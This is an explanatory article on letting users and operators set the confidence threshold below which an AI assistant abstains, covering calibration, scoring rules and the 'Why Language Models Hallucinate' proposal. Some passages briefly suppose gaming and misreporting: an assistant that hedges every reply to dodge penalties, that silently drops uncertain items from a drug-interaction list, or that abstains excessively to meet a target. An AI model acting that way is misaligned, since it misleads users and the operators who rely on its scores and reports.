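# Letting users and operators set an AI assistant's abstention threshold

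## How an assistant trades wrong answers against unanswered questions

An AI assistant built on a language model can produce an answer to almost any factual question, whether or not that answer is likely to be right. It can also decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. The abstention threshold is the probability of being right below which the assistant should abstain. Most technical work on abstention concerns how to make it accurate. Who should choose the threshold is a separate question, and one proposal is to leave it to the people who deploy or use the assistant.

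One reason to let users and operators set the threshold is that no single value suits everyone. Suppose two people ask the same assistant what year a town's bridge opened. Its best answer, 1887, has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The first person is practising for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess scores the same as a blank. The second is ordering a bronze plaque, which would have to be recast if the year were wrong, whereas if the assistant said "I don't know" she would just phone the county archive. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant answers both people, and the plaque has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the wrong year. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers neither, and the quiz player misses an answer that was probably right. Any other single threshold would also serve one of them badly, because the assistant would still answer either both or neither.

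Better training does not remove the difficulty, because both people typed the same question and the assistant cannot tell from it how much harm a wrong answer would do in each case. The more harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer, the higher the threshold should be. A formula can convert those harms into a threshold.

Three parties could supply the missing number: the developer, who trains the model; the operator, the business that deploys it as an assistant and writes its standing instructions, known as the system prompt; and the user, who asks it questions. They can apply a threshold in three ways. An operator or user can write it into the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. An operator can add a rule outside the model that withholds any answer with too low a confidence score. Or the developer can train the model to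 abstain when its confidence is below the threshold. A "cautious" setting in a product's menu has to use one of these three methods.

### Ten questions and a threshold

Every version of the idea depends on confidence, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that a particular answer is right. To get this estimate, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence, use the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, sample several answers and measure how much they agree, or train a separate program to spot mistakes. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right over many questions, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time.

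Suppose a calibrated model answers ten questions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. Because the model is calibrated, the expected number of right answers is the sum of the confidences. If the assistant answers every question, it gets 6.1 right on average. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers only the first four and gets 3.5 of them right on average.

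Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers, here 40 per cent. Answered accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, here 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5 per cent. Much of the literature instead reports the error rate among answers, which is one minus answered accuracy, and calls it "risk" or "selective risk". A threshold's operating point is the coverage and answered accuracy it produces.

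| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Expected right | Expected wrong | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 6.1 | 3.9 | 61% |
| 0.45 | 7 | 70% | 5.3 | 1.7 | 75.7% |
| 0.55 | 6 | 60% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 40% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% |
| 0.88 | 2 | 20% | 1.85 | 0.15 | 92.5% |

The table shows that going from no threshold to 0.75 removes 3.4 expected mistakes but also 2.6 right answers. Answered accuracy at 0.75 is 87.5 per cent, higher than the threshold itself, because the threshold is a minimum for each answer and most of the answers given are well above it.

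An assistant cannot be judged on accuracy or coverage (the share of questions it answers) alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical models. The first answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while the second answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. Out of all questions, the first answers 0.05 per cent wrongly and 4.95 per cent correctly, and the second answers 8 per cent wrongly and 72 per cent correctly. The first is not necessarily better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99 per cent accuracy if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison has to measure both models' accuracy at the same coverage.

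Human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* also have operating points, because they lose money for wrong answers and must decide when to press the buzzer. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Ken Jennings answered 62 per cent of the clues during his winning streak and got 92 per cent of those right.

### Moving along the curve and raising it

Plotting answered accuracy against coverage for every possible threshold gives a curve. In the ten-question example, it runs from 95 per cent accuracy at 10 per cent coverage down to 61 per cent at full coverage. A user or operator who changes the threshold only moves to another point on this curve. Getting more right answers without more mistakes requires raising the curve itself.

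*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), a paper on the IBM computer that played *Jeopardy!*, draws this distinction with two theoretical systems, each of which would get 40 per cent of all questions right if it answered everything. One has perfect confidence estimates. When it answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, 80 per cent of its answers are right, because that half contains all the questions it can get right. The other has confidence scores that carry no information, so a stricter threshold makes it answer fewer questions, but still only 40 per cent of its answers are right.

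That second case can occur even when a model is calibrated. Suppose the model in the ten-question example attached a confidence of 0.61 to every answer. It would be calibrated on average, as 61 per cent of its answers are right, yet a threshold of 0.6 would let every answer through and a threshold of 0.65 would block them all. A useful threshold also needs discrimination, which means that right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Calibration means that answers given a confidence of 0.6 are right about 60 per cent of the time, so users can read the threshold as a probability of being right.

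*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which recalibrating a model's confidence scores changed how many questions it answered without changing how it ranked its answers. The open model Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, then judged whether each answer was true. The probability it gave to "True" served as the confidence score, and the system released an answer only if that score exceeded a threshold. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the system with raw scores answered 71.0 per cent of the questions, and 35.7 per cent of those answers were wrong. After the scores were recalibrated on 500 separate questions, coverage fell to 20.2 per cent and the error rate to 23.0 per cent. The raw scores had been too high, so correcting them moved the system to a stricter point on the same curve of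 error rate against coverage.

They then trained a separate selector to recognise the model's mistakes and applied it to the same answers. Average coverage rose to 30.9 per cent while the error rate fell to 14.5 per cent. The old and new scores are easiest to compare at the threshold of 0.65, where coverage was almost the same, at about 40 and 41 per cent. The error rate there fell from 23.0 per cent with the old scores to 16.2 per cent with the new ones. No threshold on the old scores could have produced that lower error rate at the same coverage.

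Better confidence estimates matter most to people who need very few errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two confidence signals for the model Qwen-7B, the average probability of the words in its answer and the model's own check of that answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, self-checking cut the error rate from 36.9 to 27.1 per cent when the model answered 80 per cent of the questions. An operator willing to accept 10 per cent errors could have the model answer only 0.9 per cent of the questions using average probability, but 46.3 per cent using self-checking. But on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, self-checking did only modestly better than the average probability and worse than the summed probability of the words.

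The other way to raise the curve is to answer better. Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula that separates the two. Let *r₀* be the error rate when the starting model answers everything, and *c* the coverage. Let *A* be the number of answers that a method corrects, minus the number that it spoils, divided by the number of questions answered. Let *D* be the share of the withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. Then:

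error rate among answers = *r₀*/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*

In the ten-question example with a threshold of 0.75, *r₀* is 0.39 and *c* is 0.4. The threshold changes no answers, so *A* is zero. Of the six withheld answers, 3.4 would have been wrong, so *D* is about 0.57. The formula gives 0.975 − 0.85 = 0.125, which matches the earlier error rate of 12.5 per cent. If the assistant had withheld six answers at random, *D* would have been 0.39 and the error rate would have stayed at 39 per cent. The best possible choice of six gives *D* = 0.65 and no errors. At this coverage, improving the confidence estimates raises *D* within that range, while improving the model's knowledge changes *A*.

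Zhang and colleagues used the formula to examine TruthRL, a training method that rewards a model with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. They compared it with an external cutoff on the untrained model, across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL had lower error rates at equal coverage because the training had improved *A*, the models' ability to answer correctly. It was no better at choosing when to stay silent than a cutoff based on semantic entropy, a score that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The average *D* was 84.3 per cent for TruthRL and 84.6 per cent for the cutoff. It is still an open question whether larger models behave the same way, and the researchers list it as future work.

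A model trained to abstain is usually fixed at one point on the curve, whereas an external cutoff can reach any point. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the three versions differed in coverage by less than five percentage points, so the plaque buyer and the quiz player would have got much the same assistant whichever version the developer shipped.

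A question that a system declines to answer can still be answered another way. Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, studied systems that retry withheld questions, using methods such as rephrasing them or re-examining the model's other candidate answers. To illustrate the aim, they describe a model whose accuracy rises from 70 to 85 per cent when it answers only 71 per cent of questions, and whose second attempts then raise coverage to 80 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, instead trained small models to hand a stronger system the questions beyond their ability. Where a good fallback exists, abstaining does less harm, so a higher threshold makes sense.

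### From Chow's reject option to selective prediction

The idea is much older than language models. It comes from pattern recognition, in particular from machines that read printed characters, which C. K. Chow studied in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). Such a machine could assign a smudged character to the most likely letter, or reject it and leave the decision to someone else. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the best possible rule for rejecting and the general relation between errors and rejections.

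*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates Chow's rule that the machine should reject whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold *t*. How bad an error is compared with a rejection determines *t*. Raising *t* increases rejections and reduces errors. Chow also showed that the error rate can be derived directly from how rejections vary with the threshold. The ten-question example uses the same kind of reasoning to calculate error rates from the confidences, without an answer key.

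Later researchers named the field selective prediction, or selective classification. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked which combinations of error rate and coverage any learning method could achieve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to modern image classifiers and described the ideal as a classifier with a "dial" for the error rate. They argued that costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Their method therefore takes a maximum error rate from the user instead of costs, and looks for a cutoff that keeps errors within that limit with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network with an error rate of about 6.5 per cent at full coverage got below 1 per cent while still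 classifying more than 78 per cent of the images.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and it proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. A language model's confidence is an estimate, and it can be a poor one on unfamiliar material. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated a selector on TriviaQA, then applied it to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Of the answers that passed a threshold of 0.85, 33.8 per cent were marked wrong, compared with at most 15 per cent if the selector had been well calibrated. Strict grading explains some of the gap, since the automatic marker rejected a number of answers that a human reviewer accepted. Even so, an operator who had set the threshold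 to 0.85 would have had little reason to expect that a third of the answers given would be marked wrong.

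## What a threshold of 75 per cent can mean

The simplest way to turn harms into a threshold is to score the assistant like an exam candidate. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If the assistant's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average:

*p* − L(1 − *p*)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when:

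*p* > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, *t*. An error penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 gives 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 gives 90 per cent. With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so the assistant breaks even when three out of four of its answers are right.

A threshold *t* implies a penalty for mistakes of L = *t*/(1 − *t*), which rises steeply as *t* approaches 100 per cent. Moving the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent raises the penalty from 1 to 3, while moving it from 90 to 99 per cent raises it from 9 to 99. Someone who makes the second change is treating a mistake as eleven times as bad as before, which may be more than they intended.

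A large penalty can also deter a model from answering when it should. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with various penalties, including one of 8 points, which implies a threshold of about 89 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, answering earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average, so the model should answer. In one output reproduced in the paper, a model with 95 per cent confidence concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. It had compared the gain and the loss without multiplying either by its probability.

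The average score for answering can also be written as (1 + L)(*p* − *t*), so a wrong decision to answer or abstain loses few points when *p* is close to *t* and more as the gap grows. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 2.6. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this expression in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* to measure what a model loses when it answers or abstains against the rule.

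The points can change without changing the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studies a scheme that pays 1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so answering pays when *p* > *t*, as before. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, multiply the original scores by 1 − *t*, which stops the penalty from growing without limit as the threshold approaches 100 per cent. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the three schemes look like this:

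| Scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Gain from a right answer over abstaining | Loss from a wrong answer against abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, multiplied by 1 − *t* | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Payment for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Adding 0.75 to every score in the second row gives the third row. In all three schemes, a wrong answer loses three times as much as a right one gains, compared with abstaining, and this ratio alone determines the threshold.

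### When abstaining has a cost of its own

An exam can award zero for a blank, but outside an exam an unanswered question usually costs somebody something. Let R be the value of a right answer, A the value of abstaining and W the value of a wrong answer. Answering is worth *p*R + (1 − *p*)W on average, and this exceeds A when *p* is above:

*t* = (A − W)/(R − W)

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant which customs form a parcel needs. A right answer saves her 10 minutes, but a wrong one wastes 60 because the parcel comes back. If the assistant abstains, she loses the 5 minutes she spent asking. The threshold is (−5 + 60)/(10 + 60) = 55/70, or about 79 per cent. She should want an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right, even though she would lose 4 minutes on average, because she would lose 5 if the assistant abstained.

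If abstaining took none of her time, the threshold would be 60/70, or 86 per cent. If it meant 20 minutes on hold to a helpline, the threshold would fall to 40/70, or 57 per cent. A wrong answer wastes an hour in every case, so a person cannot work out the right threshold by considering only how bad a mistake would be.

The formula also gives more exact thresholds for the two people who asked about the bridge. For the quiz player, a wrong guess and a blank both score zero, so A equals W, the threshold is 0, and the assistant should always give her its best guess. For the plaque buyer, suppose recasting the plaque costs £400, phoning the archive costs £4 of her time, and a right answer costs nothing. Her threshold is then 396/400, or 99 per cent, so a setting of 90 per cent would be too low.

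Some thresholds are so low that they never apply. Wu and colleagues used questions with four choices, where a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time. If a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold is also 25 per cent, and guessing at random scores the same on average as refusing. If a right answer earns 4 points instead, the threshold drops to 20 per cent, and answering every question gives the highest expected score.

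All of this requires R, A and W to be in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that the cost of rejecting a case can be hard to define when it is measured in different units from the cost of a mistake. The operator of a medical helpline, for example, would have to weigh injuries to patients against minutes of a nurse's time. An operator who does not want to do that can instead set a target for the results, which may well also be a percentage.

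### Three readings of the same number

An operator who sets an assistant to "75 per cent" may want it to answer only if its answer has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right, which is a threshold on each answer. She may instead want at least 75 per cent of the answers it gives to be right, which is an accuracy target. Or she may want it to answer at least 75 per cent of the questions, which is a coverage target.

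Franc and colleagues treat these as three mathematical problems. The first is to minimise total loss when the loss from abstaining is known. The second is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate among answers below a limit. The third is to minimise that error rate while answering a required share of questions. They prove that the same kind of rule solves all three: rank the questions by expected loss and answer those below a cutoff, which differs between the problems.

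The ten-question example shows by how much. The model was calibrated, and its confidences were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. The last column gives the expected total score with an error penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 75 per cent.

| Meaning of "75 per cent" | Questions answered | Lowest confidence answered | Expected right | Answered accuracy | Score |
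|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each answer | 4 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 87.5% | 2.0 |
| Accuracy target | 7 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 75.7% | 0.2 |
| Coverage target | 8 | 0.40 | 5.7 | 71.3% | −1.2 |
| No threshold, for comparison | 10 | 0.10 | 6.1 | 61% | −5.6 |

(The coverage target needs eight answers because seven would be only 70 per cent. The rule in Franc and colleagues' paper would hit 75 per cent exactly, on average, by answering the eighth question half the time.)

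The accuracy target allows three more answers than the threshold does, with confidences of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Each loses points on average, and together they lose 1.8 of the 2.0 points that the first four earned. The target allows them because the first four are right 87.5 per cent of the time, so weaker answers can be added before the average falls to 75 per cent.

Terven and colleagues give a formula that explains why the score is so low. If a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, the average score per question is coverage × (answered accuracy − *t*). A system whose answered accuracy equals the threshold therefore scores zero however many questions it answers, the same as if it had always abstained.

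With an accuracy target, whether the assistant answers one question also depends on the others. Suppose the assistant receives ten more questions, all easy, and has a confidence of 0.99 in each answer. If it answers all twenty, it gets 16 right on average, or 80 per cent. It can meet a 75 per cent accuracy target without abstaining, so it now answers the question where its confidence is 0.10. With a threshold of 75 per cent on each answer, it would answer the ten easy questions and the same four as before.

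The person who asked that hardest question gets an answer with a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, while the operator sees that the assistant beat its accuracy target. Such a target can make sense for an operator who has to limit total complaints, but a user who acts on a single answer has more reason to want the threshold applied to each answer.

### What calibration guarantees

He and colleagues combine two of these readings. Their stated goal is an accuracy target, where the user names a percentage in the prompt and at least that share of the model's answers should be right. But the scores they use in training reward the model for applying a threshold to each answer.

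If every answer the assistant gives has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right, their average chance of being right is also above 75 per cent, so meeting the threshold on every answer leads to meeting the accuracy target. But the assistant applies the threshold to its confidence, which may differ from the true probability. He and colleagues therefore present the result as a description of idealised behaviour, not as a guarantee for a trained model.

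Suppose the model in the ten-question example were overconfident, so that each of its four most confident answers was 20 percentage points less likely to be right than it estimated. It would still follow its instructions by answering those four questions, but the true probabilities would be 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, an average of 67.5 per cent. With an error penalty of 3, it would lose 1.2 points, so the operator would do better not to use it. A model that underestimated its chances of being right would meet the target but withhold answers that were good enough to give.

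Calibration over a mixture of topics is not enough either, because an assistant could be overconfident about tax law and underconfident about football, with the two errors cancelling out. If an accountancy firm deployed it with a threshold of 75 per cent, fewer than 75 per cent of the assistant's answers on tax law could be right.

Even perfect calibration guarantees the target only on average. If the four answers in the original example are right or wrong independently, there is about a 7.5 per cent chance that fewer than three will be right. Over thousands of questions such bad luck mostly evens out, and statistical methods can help choose a cutoff that makes a shortfall unlikely.

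An operator who sees 80 per cent accuracy in her logs cannot conclude that the assistant is applying a threshold of 75 per cent, even if the model is calibrated. The seven answers in the table meet the accuracy target, although three of them have confidences below 75 per cent. An assistant could also answer only the questions with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, withhold the one at 0.90, and still be right 77.5 per cent of the time. Or it could meet the target by answering only the safest of the ten questions. He and colleagues rule out that kind of excessive caution by also requiring the model to answer whenever the expected score is positive.

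### Answers that do not fit the formula

So far, every reply has been counted as right, wrong or an abstention. That works for a date or a multiple-choice question. Wang and colleagues tested only questions with checkable answers, and they caution that the line between right and wrong responses is less clear in open-ended writing and dialogue.

Suppose a short biography contains twenty claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. Every claim passes a threshold of 75 per cent. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty claims are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the biography as a whole fails. For it to pass, each claim would need to be about 98.6 per cent likely to be right. If instead all the claims came from one source and were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 95 per cent. Applying the threshold to whole replies therefore requires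 estimates of how the errors are related, as well as how likely each one is.

The choice of unit can reverse the decision whether to answer. With an error penalty of 3, the biography earns 16 points on average if each claim counts separately, and loses about 1.6 if the whole text counts as a single answer. Counting claims separately seems right for a biography, where a wrong date spoils one line and an editor can correct it. In a twenty-step guide to wiring a fuse box, one wrong step could make the other nineteen worthless, so the whole guide is the better unit.

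Applying the threshold to each claim also lets the assistant abstain in part, by leaving out the claims it doubts. This can be harmful if, for example, an assistant lists the medicines that interact with a drug and silently drops the uncertain ones, because the reader may think the list is complete. The assistant would have to mention that it had left some out.

A hedged guess, such as "I'm not certain, but I think the bridge opened in 1887", is hard to score because it gives the user both an answer and a warning. If it counts as an answer, the assistant receives the full penalty when the year is wrong, despite the warning. If it counts as an abstention, the assistant can avoid ever losing points by attaching a warning to everything, while users still read its guesses and may use them.

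The choice of which replies to count as abstentions can noticeably change test results. Moon's main grader was a language model that judged from a reply's content whether it attempted an answer. A second method counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained an abstention phrase. For the open model OLMo 3 7B, at a threshold of 75 per cent, two ways of calculating the average score differed by 0.309 points, on a scale where a right answer earns 1. The choice of which replies to count as abstentions accounted for 0.273 points of that difference.

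It may be better to treat the hedged guess as a third option with its own gains and losses. In the customs form example, suppose that a warning makes the office worker check the answer before she posts the parcel. A right answer then saves her only 4 minutes, but a wrong one loses her only 12. With these figures, the best policy replaces the earlier threshold of 79 per cent with two thresholds. The assistant should abstain when its chance of being right is below about 44 per cent, hedge between 44 and 89 per cent, and answer outright above 89 per cent. This depends on her checking, because a hedged mistake loses her the full hour if she ignores the warning.

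The last difficulty is that some wrong answers do more harm than others. Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is edible. If the assistant wrongly calls it poisonous, the person misses a meal, and the penalty is 1. If it wrongly calls it edible, the person may end up in hospital, and the penalty is 99. A right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, as before. The threshold is then 50 per cent for answering "poisonous" and 99 per cent for answering "edible". The assistant should abstain when it is 97 per cent sure that the mushroom is edible, but answer when it is 60 per cent sure that it is poisonous. *MOBA (2019)*, a paper on classification problems with two possible answers, uses a pair of thresholds in this way, with a separate penalty for each kind of mistake.

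With more than two possible answers, a threshold for each may still not be enough. An assistant might be 80 per cent sure of a drug dose in two cases. In the first, the other plausible doses are slightly higher or lower. In the second, the main alternative is a tenth of the dose it is about to give, so a mistake would mean a tenfold overdose. Only the first answer may be safe to give. The general rule in Franc and colleagues' paper covers such cases by assigning a loss to every combination of given answer and true answer. The assistant picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, which need not be the most likely one, and abstains if even that loss exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. A user who can set only a single percentage cannot express those differences. To protect herself, she would have to choose a threshold strict enough for the worst mistake, which would also withhold many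 answers whose likely errors were harmless.

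## The proposal to state the threshold in the prompt

The simplest way to give an assistant a threshold is to write it into the prompt. The best-known proposal for doing so comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. Their September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes that the designers of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, tell the model how sure it should be before it answers. The proposal is mainly about tests rather than users, so letting users and operators set the threshold with the same sentence extends it.

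Kalai and colleagues start from the observation that most benchmarks reward guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of gaining a point, while a model that abstains has none. They state that under such grading, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its grading scale suggests that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair reply containing an invented fact.

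OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. With an error penalty of L, the two models score 24 − 75L and 22 − 26L, so o4-mini stays ahead only if L is below about 0.04, which is lower than almost anyone would set it.

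Adding tests for hallucination, in which a model confidently makes up false statements, would do little to change this, because developers would still compete on the existing tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold added to widely used benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software.

### The wording

The proposal is to append a sentence to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scores, including a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. This sentence can go in the prompt or the system message, and the suggested thresholds are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A threshold of 0 reproduces the usual grading, and the prompt could then tell the model to make its best guess, as in an exam. Some human exams have also penalized errors openly. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong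 answers and stated this in their instructions.

The preprint mistakenly pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. Its own formula gives 3, the figure that appears in United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts*. In a real prompt, the two numbers would conflict, because a penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 67 per cent. Under the stated threshold, a model that was 70 per cent sure should abstain, but under the stated penalty, answering would earn it 0.1 points on average.

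In April 2026 the same four researchers published an article in *Nature* that uses the term "open rubric" for a question whose scoring the model can see. Two later wordings of the instruction set the threshold through scores, one by stating the penalty for an error and the other by offering credit for abstaining. Both can express the same threshold, but a model given only the scores has to calculate it, and one model in Wu and colleagues' tests got that kind of calculation wrong.

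Kalai and colleagues want the model to apply whatever threshold the prompt states, which they call "behavioral calibration". (The preprint's definition mistakenly has the model abstain when its confidence is above the threshold instead of below it. Vempala gives the correct definition in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.) The model never has to report a probability. A tester can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether accuracy and error rates change as they should.

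### How this differs from a fixed penalty

Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea, as OpenAI acknowledges. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should specify the deduction in the prompt, and that the deduction can vary.

A "net score", by contrast, adds 1 for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. It discourages wild guesses but imposes a threshold of 50 per cent on everyone, which is too strict for the quiz player and far too lax for the plaque buyer. A model trained on one fixed penalty has the same limitation, and He and colleagues note that adapting it to a setting where errors matter more or less generally means retraining it or picking another model.

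If the test does not state the penalty, its designer's choice of penalty also decides which model wins. Suppose three models have the same knowledge and the same calibrated confidences as in the ten-question example. A bold model always answers the seven questions it is surest of, and a cautious one always answers four. The third reads the penalty and applies the matching threshold. Their expected scores are:

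| Model | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, answers seven | 3.6 | 0.2 | −10.0 |
| Cautious, answers four | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Reads the penalty | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The bold model beats the cautious one at a penalty of 1 but loses to it at 3 and 9, so developers would have reason to argue over the right penalty. The model that reads the penalty does at least as well as both others in every column. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that one model may be best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. Otherwise, only a model that is always right can be.

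Kalai and colleagues say that the thresholds for this purpose could be "somewhat arbitrary or even random", since a fair test requires only that the model knows the rule. They considered matching the penalty to real-world harm but called it impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A control for users does need that match, because if the plaque buyer picks her threshold at random, the assistant can follow it perfectly and still give her the wrong year.

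### The case for telling the model what a mistake costs

As an argument for a control, the proposal has four steps:

1. The harm done by a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why.
2. The model cannot know that harm unless someone tells it.
3. A model that has been told can adjust when it answers and when it abstains.
4. So someone should tell it.

OpenAI says in its summary that errors are worse than abstentions, but this only ranks the two outcomes and is consistent with any threshold above zero. Even if it is true everywhere, it doesn't show that the harm from errors varies too little to matter, or that a single cautious setting would serve nearly everyone.

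A more awkward problem is that the scheme ignores differences in severity between mistakes within a single task, as in the mushroom example. Kalai and colleagues concede this and call "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but they reply that it is still better than the false dichotomy of right and wrong. That seems fair for benchmarks, since current scoring is even cruder, but it helps the person with the mushroom much less.

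An assistant might infer the stakes from the request or the system prompt, so the claim that a model cannot know the harm is too strong. For example, a user might mention that a date is about to go on a bronze plaque, or an operator's system prompt might describe a pharmacy helpline. A capable assistant should use such clues, and a user who has already explained about the plaque may reasonably feel that the assistant should work out the percentage itself.

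A model cannot infer the stakes when the request contains no clue to them, as with the question about the bridge. Kalai and colleagues call a related problem "latent context": a user who asks about phones may mean landlines, and nothing in the text reveals it. Inferred stakes are also hard to check. If an assistant withholds an answer that had a 70 per cent chance of being right, an observer cannot tell whether it misjudged its own knowledge or assumed that a mistake would do serious harm. With a stated threshold of 60 per cent, the observer can rule out the second explanation. This step is therefore sensible if it means that a model often cannot know the harm, and that a stated number should override its guess when someone supplies one.

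### Can a model that is told adjust?

The preprint opens with an example of a model failing to follow a threshold stated in words. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Asked on the same condition how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

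Two questions put to one model, since superseded, are limited evidence. A numerical threshold might work better than a vague condition, but the preprint offers no evidence that it does. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, and according to the preprint, existing models may or may not show behavioural calibration. The *Nature* article adds experiments on SimpleQA.

Abbott's blog post *Why language models hallucinate*, a reply to OpenAI's summary, argues that language models are trained to produce fluent text and should not be expected to tell valid statements from invalid ones. He compares them to a 3D printer, which can make a detailed object but cannot judge whether it is fit for its purpose. If he is right, stating a threshold in the prompt is useless, because the model has nothing to compare with it.

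Abbott and the researchers both say that the text used in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word, carries no labels marking statements as true or false. They disagree about whether models nevertheless acquire some signal of when they are right, and here the evidence is against Abbott. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that shows the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning. The self-checks and trained selectors described earlier also separated right answers from wrong ones far better than chance. A 3D printer has no comparable signals, though a model's are imperfect and it may not use them when deciding whether to answer.

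OpenAI also suggests that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has never learned any Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it is. The example is less reassuring about thresholds than it seems, because raising a threshold from 60 to 80 per cent changes the reply only to questions the model half knows, where judging confidence is hard.

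How much a stated threshold could help also depends on why models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says they do so because they cannot retrieve the fact and because their training rewarded them for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the earlier paper's analysis concerns the training objective and does not separate these two causes empirically. The later study tries to separate them experimentally by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. Stating a penalty in the prompt cannot supply a missing fact and can at best remove the reason to guess, so the theory alone does not show how many errors it would prevent.

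### From benchmarks to real prompts

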